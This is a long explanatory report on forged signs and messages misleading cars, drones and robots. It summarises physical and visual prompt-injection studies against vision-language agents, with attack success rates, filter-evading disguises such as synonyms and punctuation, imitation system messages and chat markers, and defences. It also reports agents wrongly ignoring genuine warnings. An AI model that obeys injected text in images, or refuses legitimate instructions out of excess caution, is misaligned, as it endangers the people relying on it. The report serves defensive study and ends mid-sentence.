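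A radio message can carry a valid signature and still be false. A car's owner could tamper with the radio unit, or an attacker could feed false readings to an intact one. Pham and Xiong explain that messages on a car's internal network have no field that identifies or authenticates their source, so one compromised component can send false data to the others. If the radio unit takes the car's speed from that network, a compromised component could cause it to sign a false speed.

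The table sets out how far this protection extends, including for two kinds of drone data.

| Data | What protects it | What an approved sender could still falsify |
|---|---|---|
| A car's position and speed | Signature under IEEE 1609.2 or the European standard | Where the car is and how it is moving |
| Traffic-light phase and lane map | The same, with a roadside certificate | The light's colour, the time left and the lane layout |
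| Road signs and work zones by radio | The same, with a roadside certificate | Speed limits and lane closures in the area it covers |
| Work-zone data on the web | Usually a secure connection to the publisher, with no signature on each record | Any closure on the publisher's roads |
| Drone identity broadcasts | US rules don't require a signature | The drone's position and its operator's |
| Files of drone zones | Depends on how the drone or its app downloads them | The borders of a zone and the hours it applies |

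Many US states publish lists of roadworks online in a shared format. A map company that downloads a list over a secure connection can verify that it came from the state's server. This protection ends when the company passes the data on to cars. The state doesn't sign the individual records, so the cars have to trust the company.

Remote ID broadcasts give a drone's identity and position. Anyone can send one for a drone that doesn't exist. If a delivery drone used these broadcasts to avoid other aircraft, a few fake ones could keep it away from its landing pad, which would be a false prohibition. In 2024, engineers published a way to sign the broadcasts, but a signature would not prove that the position was correct.

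### What one lying car did to a traffic light

Chen, Yin and colleagues measured how much harm an approved sender can do in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018). They studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets traffic lights using the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. The attacker had a single car and couldn't fake another sender's identity, so it sent false data in messages with valid signatures.

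I-SIG chooses the signal timing that should cause the least total delay. When only some cars have radios, it estimates how many others are waiting by treating the stopped car reported farthest from the junction as the end of a queue. A false report of one stopped car can therefore add a long line of imaginary ones. If each car takes up 7 metres, reporting a car stopped 210 metres from the junction adds about 30 cars. The system then gives green time to an empty lane while real cars wait elsewhere.

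The researchers tested the attack in a traffic simulator. In the worst cases, one car sending false messages made traffic flow 23.4% worse than it would have without I-SIG. When the simulation used the layout and traffic of a real junction, the attack could block a whole approach road. During the blockage, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

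The result applies to one control system in simulated traffic, and a system that estimated queues differently might resist the attack better. But the attack worked because I-SIG inferred dozens of cars from one sender's unverified claim, a weakness other systems could share. A camera or a sensor in the road could check whether the stopped car was there, and the researchers suggested using roadside sensors this way.

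The US certificate system gives each car about 20 certificates for the same week, so that nobody can easily track it by its signature. An attacker could use several of these at once to make one car appear to be a small group. An authority can revoke the certificates after it detects the false messages, but a traffic light has to react within seconds.

### How widely vehicles use these messages

Most cars can't be fooled by a forged roadside message because they have no radio to receive one. The US Department of Transportation began funding pilot projects for these radios in 2016, with more than $45 million for Wyoming, New York City and Tampa. In 2023 the US road-safety regulator withdrew a proposal to require the radios in new cars. In November 2024 the Federal Communications Commission adopted final rules for a newer type of radio based on mobile-phone technology, which replaces the type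 used in many of the pilots. Before then, anyone building a roadside network risked choosing equipment that cars would not support.

Europe has gone further with production cars. Volkswagen launched its eighth-generation Golf in 2019 with a short-range radio that exchanges hazard warnings with other vehicles and roadside equipment. These warnings are mainly for the driver, so a false message would more likely cause a needless alarm than an unsafe manoeuvre. The risk would grow if cars braked or crossed junctions based on a message alone.

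Carmakers' readiness for dishonest senders is harder to assess. Pham and Xiong reviewed 184 papers from 2000 to 2020 and found no strong connection between academic research on vehicle security and industry practice. They also found no evidence that cars on the market could defend against some of the newer attacks. Their review predates the current US radio rules, and carmakers keep much of their security work private.

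The effect of a forged restricted zone on a drone depends on whether the software blocks the flight or only warns the pilot. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to stop its drones from taking off in many restricted areas. In January 2025 it replaced those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. A forged zone is now less likely to ground a DJI drone there, but a pilot can also dismiss a real warning about an airport.

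## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

News reports from 2025 and 2026 contain no confirmed case of a forged sign deceiving a robot or self-driving vehicle in everyday service. In the closest case, a man in Denver has repeatedly trapped robotaxis with traffic cones. However, people have forged and tampered with public signs in many cities, and researchers have fooled cars sold to the public.

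This finding comes from news searches about robotaxis, fake signs and cones. The searches didn't cover delivery robots or drones, and they included only one entry from an incident database, so they may have missed some cases.

### Fake codes on parking meters

Criminals stick fake QR codes on parking meters to steal from the people who scan them. By early June 2025, parking staff in Orlando, Florida, had recovered about 200 of the stickers, according to ClickOrlando's *Warning issued over fake QR codes on downtown Orlando parking meters* (2025). The City of Mississauga's *City warns about fraudulent QR codes on parking machines* (2026) describes a similar scam that reached Canada in April 2026. That September, Auckland Transport (2026) reported a handful of stickers on its meters, after others had appeared in Wellington and Christchurch.

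In Northern Ireland, scammers put their own stickers over genuine QR codes in car parks, and drivers who entered their card details then found unauthorised payments, according to the PSNI notice *Police are encouraging drivers to be aware of QR Code car park scams*. In Aberdeen, the fake website first took a small payment for parking, and victims found much larger sums missing later that day, according to STV News' *Warning issued after fake QR codes found on parking meters across city*. The small payment probably made the site seem genuine.

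These crimes show that strangers can put up many false codes in busy public places, and that some people have a reason to. The victims were people with phones, so the crimes aren't evidence that the same trick has worked on a robot. There is also less motive to target robots, because a delivery robot that scans a code on a door has no card details to enter, although a thief might want to redirect its cargo.

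People can make some checks that a robot might not. The genuine codes in Orlando are printed directly on the surface, so police told drivers to look for stickers. Auckland Transport uses no QR codes on its meters, so it could tell people not to scan any. A robot's operator could similarly program it to ignore QR codes wherever the operator hasn't put any up.

### Tampered crosswalks and message boards

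In April 2025, crosswalk buttons in several Silicon Valley cities began playing imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The buttons normally play spoken messages, mainly to help pedestrians who can't see the signal. FOX 29's *I'm so alone* reported that officials had found four affected locations in Redwood City and were investigating another near Meta's campus in Menlo Park. Language Log's *Crosswalk protest art* (2025) described a similar case that occurred within days in Seattle, this time with the voice of Jeff Bezos.

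In Palo Alto, a city employee reported that the voice at one crosswalk wasn't working properly, and the city then found the problem at 12 downtown intersections. The messages were obvious jokes. A false announcement that it was safe to cross would have been more dangerous and harder to notice.

Palo Alto responded by turning off the voice announcements, according to WDEF's *Crosswalk Buttons Hacked To Sound Like Musk, Zuckerberg*. This stopped the false messages but also left blind pedestrians without the real announcements.

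Pranksters have also changed the messages on electronic roadwork boards. In January 2009, someone altered one in Austin, Texas, to warn drivers of zombies ahead. A robot that checked whether such a board looked official and stood in the right place would find nothing wrong, because only the words are false. Neither the boards nor the crosswalks are known to have misled a robot, although the Black Hat demonstration showed that speech can also affect one.

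### Tests on cars that people could buy

In 2017, security researchers at Cisco printed speed limit signs on plain paper and held them up while a car drove past. The car showed the driver the false limits, including one of 130 mph, according to Portcullis Labs' *Is your sign signed?* (2017). The signs affected only the display. The researchers also asked what would happen if a car with an automatic speed limiter detected a false 20 mph sign on a 70 mph motorway, but they didn't test this.

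A test by the security company McAfee changed how a car drove. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how its researchers first designed stickers that made a webcam-based sign recogniser misread speed limits. They then showed a 35 mph sign altered with stickers to two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars had Tesla's Hardware Pack 1, which used a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip. The camera read the sign as 85 mph.

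The researchers removed stickers to find out how many the attack needed. One piece of black electrical tape about two inches long, extending the middle of the 3, was enough, so an attacker who knew this could carry out the attack without a computer. Many people who saw the sign didn't realise that anyone had altered it.

The misreading mattered because these Teslas could set their cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver double-tapped the control lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it reached that speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 85 mph needs about six times the distance to stop as one at 35 mph.

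McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. Neither had announced plans to fix the older system when the results came out in February 2020, but Mobileye said its newer cameras dealt with the problem. The researchers briefly tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, and the attack didn't appear to work. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye and didn't appear to read speed limit signs.

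Portcullis Labs suggested rejecting any speed above the national maximum. This would block the 130 mph sign in Britain, but not necessarily the 85 mph sign in the United States, where a Texas toll road has that limit. It would not block a false 20 mph sign on a motorway either. Comparing the sign with a map would help in all three cases, and Fortune (2020) reported that carmakers were already adding such maps. However, a genuine temporary limit at roadworks would also differ from the map.

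Povolny, one of the McAfee researchers, told Fortune that attackers were unlikely to use the method until cars were truly autonomous. Such cars are now common in some cities. Waymo's have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. But the McAfee result applies to old hardware, and most of the sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on newer production cars failed.

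### The man with the cones

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, and police believe one man has since egged its cars at least 30 times. He pulls his Toyota in front of a robotaxi to stop it, then puts traffic cones around it. The cars treat cones as marking places they may not enter (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*).

This is a deliberate attack on deployed autonomous vehicles, and the cones work much like a false prohibition. But they are ordinary cones, not altered signs, and they also physically block the car. The Toyota has already stopped the car when the cones appear, so their effect is hard to judge. A row of cones across an open lane, with room for the car to drive around it, would better test the cones as signs.

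The man's motive is unknown. The cleaning bill was about $2,000, and the district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage. City officials were still looking for a legal way to stop him. If a forged sign only makes a robotaxi wait or take a detour, prosecutors may also doubt that it's a crime.

### Accidents with genuine signs

The other failures on record involve genuine signs and signals, and there is no evidence that anyone meant to cause them. Most details come from the recall reports that companies file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

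NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. Six times in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars failed to recognise motorway ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

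The report gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. Better sign recognition would fix only the first, so Waymo's update also changed the priorities and made the cars slow down whenever they detected a possible construction zone.

Waymo cars had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again while the signal was still showing, although they had to wait until it ended.

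In September 2026, a driverless Waymo car drove through a Denver farmers' market while vendors were setting up. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market*, an entry in an incident registry, gives two accounts. The organisers said the car drove around the barricades. A local television station reported that someone had moved the barricades aside for vendors, and that the car followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign. If the second account is right, an attacker might produce the same result by moving a barricade, without forging a sign.

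Waymo's problems on motorways continued after the software update in June. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that in November a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and that California ordered the company to suspend its motorway service. The officers were using a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes. Waymo then issued another recall, covering closed lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

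In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that obeys hand signals more readily will handle real officers better, but it may also be easier for an impostor to direct. Likewise, a car that slows down at any hint of roadworks will be safer around real workers but easier to delay with a few stolen cones.

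### Why attacks may be rare, or go unnoticed

Targets are still few. In 2020, Mobileye's cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles, but those vehicles had drivers who could notice a mistake and brake. Waymo's July 2026 recall covered fewer than 4,000 vehicles. Robots that plan with a vision-language model are newer still.

An attacker who just wants to stop a robotaxi also has easier methods. People have set Waymos on fire, smashed them and slashed their tyres. The man in Denver needed only a car, some cones and eggs, whereas a forged sign may take several attempts and still fail. Parking scams bring in money, but it's less clear how a stranger would profit from sending a robot to the wrong door.

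It is also hard to know how often a forged sign would work if someone tried. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles' sensors, found that the field still lacks a comprehensive evaluation in changing, real-world conditions.

Some attacks may have happened without anyone recognising them. An attacker can remove a forged sign within minutes, so an investigator might find an ordinary street. A needless detour delays a robot by only a few minutes, which its operator might not notice. Parking fraud is easier to detect because victims can find the theft on a bank statement. Austin's police relied on this when they asked people to file a report if they suspected a card breach after paying at a City of Austin meter.

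A robot's log may make its response to a forged sign look correct. If a delivery robot turns back from a door and records "no robots sign detected, delivery cancelled", the entry would be the same whether the sign was genuine or forged. A vision-language model's written explanation doesn't solve this, since it may cite the forged sign as a good reason for the decision. To find the forgery, someone would need a saved picture of the sign, its location and a list of the signs that were supposed to be there.

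People are more likely to notice a false permission than a false prohibition, because a car in a construction zone is easy to see. Waymo could also compare the Phoenix events with road crews' planned closures. A false prohibition leaves a car on an open road or a robot outside a building, and nobody may ask why it is there.

A lack of reports therefore says little unless we know what share of attacks people would detect. If attacks occur at random, and their rate is high enough that we would expect three reports, there is only a 5% chance of seeing none. This gives a rough upper limit:

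attacks per mile < 3 ÷ (miles driven × share of attacks that become known)

If Waymo's 270 million miles had produced no reports of forged signs, and every attack became known, the attack rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles. That is about two attacks a year at Waymo's current 4 million miles a week. If only 1% of attacks became known, there could be up to four a week.

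## Can an agent judge for itself which signs to follow?

An agent can only partly judge for itself which signs to follow. It can often reject a sign whose words don't fit its task or the scene, but it can't distinguish a genuine sign from a plausible forgery that looks the same. It can also wrongly reject a real warning, and many defences against forged signs make that mistake more common.

Chang, Xue and colleagues illustrate the difficulty in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026) with three signs that all read "TURN RIGHT". The first directs a vehicle around a roadblock, the second is irrelevant to the vehicle's task, and an attacker put up the third to send the vehicle off a cliff.

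### Two kinds of error

Chang and colleagues call it a fail-closed error when an agent ignores a sign that would have led to a safe plan. They call it a fail-open error when an agent obeys a misleading sign that makes the plan unsafe or goes against the user's wishes. The term "fail-closed" is confusing here because it usually describes a system that stops when something goes wrong, but in this case it includes a car that ignores a sign and drives into a roadblock because its user said to go straight.

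Software agents have the same problem. *RAISED* (2026) points out that outside material may contain legitimate instructions, such as a message telling an agent to enter a code, so an agent that ignores all instructions from outside has also failed.

A robot could put its user's order first. When Qian and colleagues gave seven robot models a spoken task and a visual cue for a different one, no model completed the cue's task. But even when the user told them to follow the cue, the models completed only 0% to 61% of the cues' tasks, so they may have ignored the conflicting cues partly because they were unable to follow them, as the researchers acknowledge. With no order from a user, they completed the cue's task 32% to 60% of the time, so a robot waiting for its next job may be especially easy to redirect. A robot that always put its user first would also ignore warnings about dangers the user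 doesn't know about.

### What seven models did without protection

Chang and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on images containing either a helpful notice or a misleading instruction. One agent edited photographs that contained, for example, a copyright warning or an instruction to make a different edit. The other planned household tasks from pictures of rooms, where a sign might say that the microwave was out of use or tell the agent to throw a credit card in the bin.

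The main tests used 250 photo-editing cases and 100 household cases. In both sets, software added the text to a corner of the picture, so neither was a physical test. An agent counted as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's goal than to the user's order.

The table shows how often each model followed each kind of text, with and without the researchers' defence. The scores appear to come from the photo-editing test.

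| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
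| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 would score perfectly on a test that measured only attacks, but it also ignored 96% of the helpful notices. Most of the models detected more than 80% of the text when the researchers asked them to look for it, so a failure to detect text doesn't explain this.

The paper states that most models followed misleading text more readily than helpful text, but in these scores every model except Claude followed helpful text more readily. Elsewhere, it gives a different rate, 55.9%, for GPT-4o following helpful text without the defence, in what seems to be the same test. The defence made a large difference whichever figure is right.

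### Reading, judging and planning separately

The defence splits the agent's work into three calls to the same model:

1. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the picture, without deciding what to do about them.
2. The second call receives this list, the user's order and some safety rules for the type of job. It decides whether the text is helpful or misleading.
3. The third call makes the plan. If the text is helpful, the model plans from the text alone and no longer receives the user's order. If the text is misleading, the model is under instructions to ignore it and do what the user asked.

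Suppose a delivery robot finds a notice that the floor inside is wet and robots must wait. The first call copies out the notice, the second accepts it as a safety rule, and the third outputs the command to wait. If the text is instead an advertisement inviting passers-by in for coffee, the second call should reject it.

Most of the models needed both extra calls, one to list the text and one to judge it. When Gemini listed the text but didn't judge it, it followed misleading text 36.0% of the time, up from 5.5%, apparently because reading signs more carefully made it more likely to follow all of them. When it judged the text without listing it first, it followed almost no helpful text. GPT-4o was an exception and did nearly as well with the judging call alone.

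Across the photo-editing and household tests, the full defence reduced the average rate at which models followed misleading text to 2.46%, and most models still followed more than 95% of helpful text. DeepSeek followed only 38% of helpful text in the table above. Its second call made the right decision 71% of the time, so the defence depends heavily on the model that runs it.

Three calls in a row also take longer than one. If each took a second, a car at 30 mph would travel about 40 metres before it had a plan, compared with 13 metres for a single call. A delivery robot can more easily stop and wait.

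A wrong decision can have serious consequences too, because the third call drops the user's order completely once the second call has accepted a sign. A single decision also doesn't work when a door has one genuine notice and one forged one.

### What the judge can recognise

In the photo-editing test, both types of helpful notice prohibited changing the picture, while the misleading text told the agent to do something else. A judge could have scored almost perfectly by obeying every prohibition and rejecting every other order. The judge's instructions are close to that rule, since it must decide whether the text is a legitimate prohibition or an attempt to take over the task, so the judge would probably obey a forged "no robots" sign. The main tests contained no false prohibitions, so the low error rates are little evidence of how well it would handle them.

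An attacker who puts up a written sign needs the reading call to read it correctly, and has to cause an error only in the judging call. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker now has to cause errors in both calls, which may be true when the attack distorts the picture instead.

The study's one test on a real robot used a JetCobot arm controlled by GPT-4o. The user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note warned that the paint on the toy was wet. The arm ignored the note without the defence but alerted the user when the defence was on. In a second trial, words on a nearby artwork made the arm refuse a legitimate request without the defence, but it completed the task with the defence on.

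In the edited street scenes, the unprotected model had got both signs wrong, but the protected agent drove past the advertisement and stopped at the "Road Closed" sign. The researchers also repeated the rooftop attack by Burbano and colleagues, in which a sign falsely marks a roof as safe to land on. The protected agent rejected the sign because it detected people on the roof. These are single demonstrations, so they don't establish a success rate.

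This kind of judgement can work when the picture contains evidence that the sign is false, as it did in the rooftop example. If the danger had been a weak roof, the agent would have had nothing to compare the sign with.

### Filters that block too much or too little

A filter removes suspicious text before the agent acts on it. Chang and colleagues tried one that removed any written instruction or warning from GPT-4o's pictures. It stopped all the misleading text but also all the helpful text. With ordinary text-recognition software instead, GPT-4o followed 1% to 5% of misleading text but only 24% to 36% of helpful text. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, covering every word also stopped all the misleading text.

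The three-call defence did better in the same comparison. Across seven styles of attack, GPT-4o followed 1% to 5% of misleading text and 81% to 100% of helpful text. The lowest figure, 81%, was for text that falsely said the task was already complete. After the first call copies such a claim from the picture, the claim can influence the later calls like any typed prompt injection.

Li and colleagues designed a more selective filter for smart glasses. Text-recognition software finds each piece of writing, and a language model scores it from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an attack. The filter blurs anything that scores above 0.7. Without the filter, Qwen3-VL-235B obeyed every attack in three of the real-world tasks, including one about whether the way ahead was safe. With the filter, it obeyed 12% to 15% of them. The researchers acknowledge that their attack texts were fairly explicit.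 The filter would have little to detect in a forged sign that merely names the wrong door.

Guard models built for other purposes are poor at catching injected instructions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely available safety filter, on prompt injections against software agents. The filter missed 46% of the injections and wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate actions. It looks for harmful content, which an order to go to a different building doesn't contain.

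Showing a guard the scene doesn't necessarily help either. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guards on simulated household robots whose users gave harmful commands. One guard, EMBGuard, missed 33% of attacks when it checked only the text of a command and 64% when it also received the robot's camera view. These attacks came from users rather than signs, but the result suggests that adding an image can make a guard worse at detecting dangerous words.

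The three-call defence was much weaker against computed noise, meaning pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Chang and colleagues used Qwen's weights to design noise that made the photo-editing agent follow a misleading goal 85% to 94% of the time. With the defence, it still did so 34% to 56% of the time.

Saving the picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, reduced the rate to between 3% and 8%. It also erased the "helpful" goals in this test, but the researchers had hidden those in noise too, unlike the messages on real warning signs. Noise designed for Qwen almost never worked on GPT-4o. The noise also has to cover the whole digital picture, so it threatens photo-editing software more than a robot looking at a door.

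### A filter for a simulated robot

In *RIPA* (June 2026), Dorzhiev tested written attacks on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Text-recognition software reads a label, a language model turns the words into a destination, and ordinary code drives the robot there. The genuine label sent the robot to zone A, and the attacker wanted it to go to zone B.

The attack text came in three types. One openly told the model to drop its earlier instructions, one was laid out like a new system message, and one imitated the markers that separate instructions in chat software. Each model was tested 100 times with each type.

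| Model | Approximate size (billions of parameters) | Open order | Imitation system message | Imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Larger models were not consistently better at resisting the attacks. Every attack succeeded against the smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model, while two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted the open order. The models also differ in maker and training, so the test can't isolate the effect of size.

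As in the fruit-sorting test, many of the repeated runs were near copies of one another, so 100 runs provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would. Twelve of the 15 rates are exactly 0% or 100%. Repetition did matter for DeepSeek, which seemed to follow the imitation markers every time after five runs, but followed them only 61% of the time when tested further.

Dorzhiev's filter has two stages. The first looks for suspicious phrases and layouts, and blocks any text that names both zones. Other suspicious text goes to the second stage, where a small language model judges whether it is malicious. Text that doesn't look suspicious goes straight to the robot.

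The filter stopped all the known attack patterns, which had succeeded 83.5% of the time on average without it. Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways, using synonyms, business messages, altered spelling, claims of authority and false information about the task. The robot went where the attacker wanted in 58 of 570 trials, or 10.2%.

All 58 successes came from two of the 19 texts, and an attacker needs only one that works. One text used a synonym missing from the filter's list and worked in all 30 trials. The other broke up its words with punctuation and worked in 28. The first stage passed both as harmless, so the model in the second stage could not stop them.

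The filter blocked none of 20 ordinary commands, but the sample is so small that the true rate of wrongly blocked commands could be as high as about 14%. The rule about naming two zones could also be dangerous. One of the blocked texts was a safety alert saying that zone A was contaminated and sending the robot to zone B. The filter would also block a real alert with the same wording.

The robot took its destination from the label, so someone who could replace the label could print one that named only zone B. This would be the simplest forgery, and it wouldn't need a disguise because it would contain nothing for the filter to block.

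Dorzhiev also tested two other attack routes with DeepSeek. Spoken attacks, transcribed by speech-recognition software, succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials. False distance readings made the robot turn or stop in all 90 trials, and the filter doesn't check those readings. But that attack requires access to the robot's internal messages, and someone with that access could probably drive the robot directly.

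### More recent models

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026) tested attacks on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using scanned documents rather than robots. The user asked an ordinary question about a document after the attacker had added one line of text at the top. An attack counted as a success only if the model sent another program exactly the command the attacker wanted.

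Ordinary written orders succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-5.5, 0% against Claude and 18% against Gemini. Chen and colleagues instead put the start of the attacker's desired answer in the picture, so the model only had to repeat it rather than choose between two tasks. Another model then rewrote the line up to 1,600 times, using the target's replies to improve it. This raised the success rates to 47% against both GPT-5.5 and Claude, and 85% against Gemini.

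The researchers then tried seven defences on the finished pictures.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Tell the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Tell the model to send commands only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Save the picture as a low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrink the picture and enlarge it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
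| Supply a copy of the text without suspected attacks | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the picture | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Supply a full copy of the text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence brought the rate close to zero on all three models. These results may also overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker didn't adapt the pictures to any of the defences.

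The success rates for robots could be higher or lower. A distant sign looks small, and text 8 pixels high worked only 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude, though it worked 76% of the time on Gemini. A robot planner that can choose only from a short list of moves also leaves an attacker fewer commands to aim for. But the attacker needs just one of those moves, which is much easier to get than a long command with every detail correct.

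### Most rejected signs would be genuine

Even a small error rate matters when nearly all signs are genuine. Suppose a fleet of robots meets 10,000 genuine signs and 10 forged ones a day. If the robots follow 95% of the genuine signs and 2.46% of the forged ones, they ignore 500 genuine signs a day and obey a forged one about every four days.

The table compares this with other rates from the study by Chang and colleagues.

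| Agent | Genuine signs ignored per day | Forged signs followed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes all written instructions | 10,000 | None |
| GPT-4o without protection | 3,500 | About four every five days |
| Three-call defence, at 95% and 2.46% | 500 | About one every four days |
| GPT-4o with the three-call defence | 100 | About one every two weeks |

With the 95% and 2.46% rates, the robots ignore about 2,000 genuine signs for every forgery they follow. If harm is the only concern, reducing the 500 ignored signs should come first unless following a forgery does, on average, more than 2,000 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine sign. The right balance depends on the sign, since ignoring a notice about a blocked path may delay the robot by a minute, while ignoring a warning about a missing floor could destroy it or injure someone.

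The robots would reject about 510 signs a day, and only 10 of those, or 2%, would be forged. A person who spent one minute checking each rejected sign would need eight and a half hours a day.

The estimate for forged signs also assumes that each one is an independent attempt with the same chance of success. A real attacker would copy any sign that worked. If one forged sign fools the fleet's model, ten copies on ten doors might all succeed on the same day.

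### When a genuine sign and a forgery look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a limit that no improvement in judgement can remove. Suppose that a genuine sign and a forged one give an agent exactly the same information, and that the agent follows such a sign with probability p. Then

chance of following the forgery + chance of ignoring the genuine sign = p + (1 − p) = 1

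If a delivery robot obeys 90% of notices saying that a door is closed to robots, it will obey a perfect forgery 90% of the time and ignore the genuine notice 10% of the time. A more cautious robot makes one of these errors less often but the other more often. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more.

The proof doesn't show that such a pair exists in every situation. For example, an agent that can see a crowded roof can tell that a sign calling it empty is false. But forgeries without obvious clues are already hard for filters to detect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two prompt-injection detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that an email assistant had permission to act. The other half were almost identical but made no such claim. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

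A low success rate for fixed attacks is also weak evidence that an agent can resist a persistent attacker. An email assistant using Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for fewer than 1% of the original false emails. After another model repeatedly rewrote the emails in response to the assistant's replies, the assistant fell for 96.7%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant could not check.

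More evidence can remove the limit by letting the robot distinguish the two cases. It could ask its operator, check the university's list of closed doors, or look for cryptographic proof of the sign's origin. If the door were not on the list, the robot would have reason to doubt the notice, however genuine it looked.

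## How can a sign prove who issued it?

The issuer can add a digital signature to the sign, a code that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. A forger can copy the look of a "no robots" notice but can't sign a new one. The mathematics is decades old, and the harder problems are fitting a signature on a sign so that a moving machine can read it and deciding whose keys the machine should trust.

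### Places that announce their own rules

An early design of this kind was for smart glasses and other devices that record all the time. A locker room may have a sign that bans cameras, but the wearer has to notice it and remember to switch the device off. *World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing* (Roesner, Molnar and colleagues, 2014) proposed sending the ban to the device through a QR code, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or a sound. All camera and microphone data passes through a trusted part of the operating system, which can block or edit it before any app gets it, and only the wearer can override a rule.

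This lets strangers control other people's devices. A criminal could announce a false ban to switch off nearby cameras, and a prankster could cancel a bathroom's camera ban. The researchers therefore added "passports", signed certificates that contain a rule and a description of the place or object it covers. A policy authority checks that the applicant owns the place, then signs the passport. The device checks the signature and compares the description, such as the boundaries of a campus or the number plate of a car, with its surroundings. If they don't match, it ignores the passport.

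A device that finds no valid passport usually allows recording, because putting passports on every harmless object would be impractical. An attacker can therefore enable prohibited recording just by taking the sign down. Roesner and colleagues suggest installing a monitor that raises an alarm if the sign disappears, or having passing devices report which signs they detect.

They built a prototype from a laptop and a Kinect, Microsoft's depth camera, and made one recording in each of five settings. The table shows some of the results.

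| Place or person, and signal | Camera frames | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, QR code | 1,946 | None |
| Bathroom, Bluetooth | 1,946 | Blocking began 2.1 seconds early and ended 7.8 seconds late |
| Bathroom, audible tone | 1,946 | 81 frames not blocked |
| Person wearing a QR code | 1,244 | 13.5 seconds before the first detection, then 88 frames missed |
| Office, Wi-Fi | 2,823 | 1.4 seconds late, then 171 frames missed and 417 wrongly blocked |

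The delay with the person was long because they were walking up a corridor and the code was too far away to read. When the software also used its last few readings, the number of missed frames fell from 88 to 20.

Loading a passport took 228 milliseconds on average, including 198 milliseconds waiting for the network. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 34 cm while the passport loaded. Without a connection, the prototype failed to load the passport.

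The prototype didn't check any signatures, because the researchers considered that problem well studied. Their results show that a device can detect and follow announced rules, but not whether it would resist a forger.

### How a signature works

Ed25519, a common signature scheme, uses points on a mathematical curve, including a publicly known, fixed starting point, B. The issuer picks a huge secret number a, the private key, and publishes A = a·B, the public key. Calculating A from a is quick, but the scheme is secure only if nobody can work backwards from A to a.

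To sign a message M, the issuer's software takes another secret number r, different for each message, and calculates

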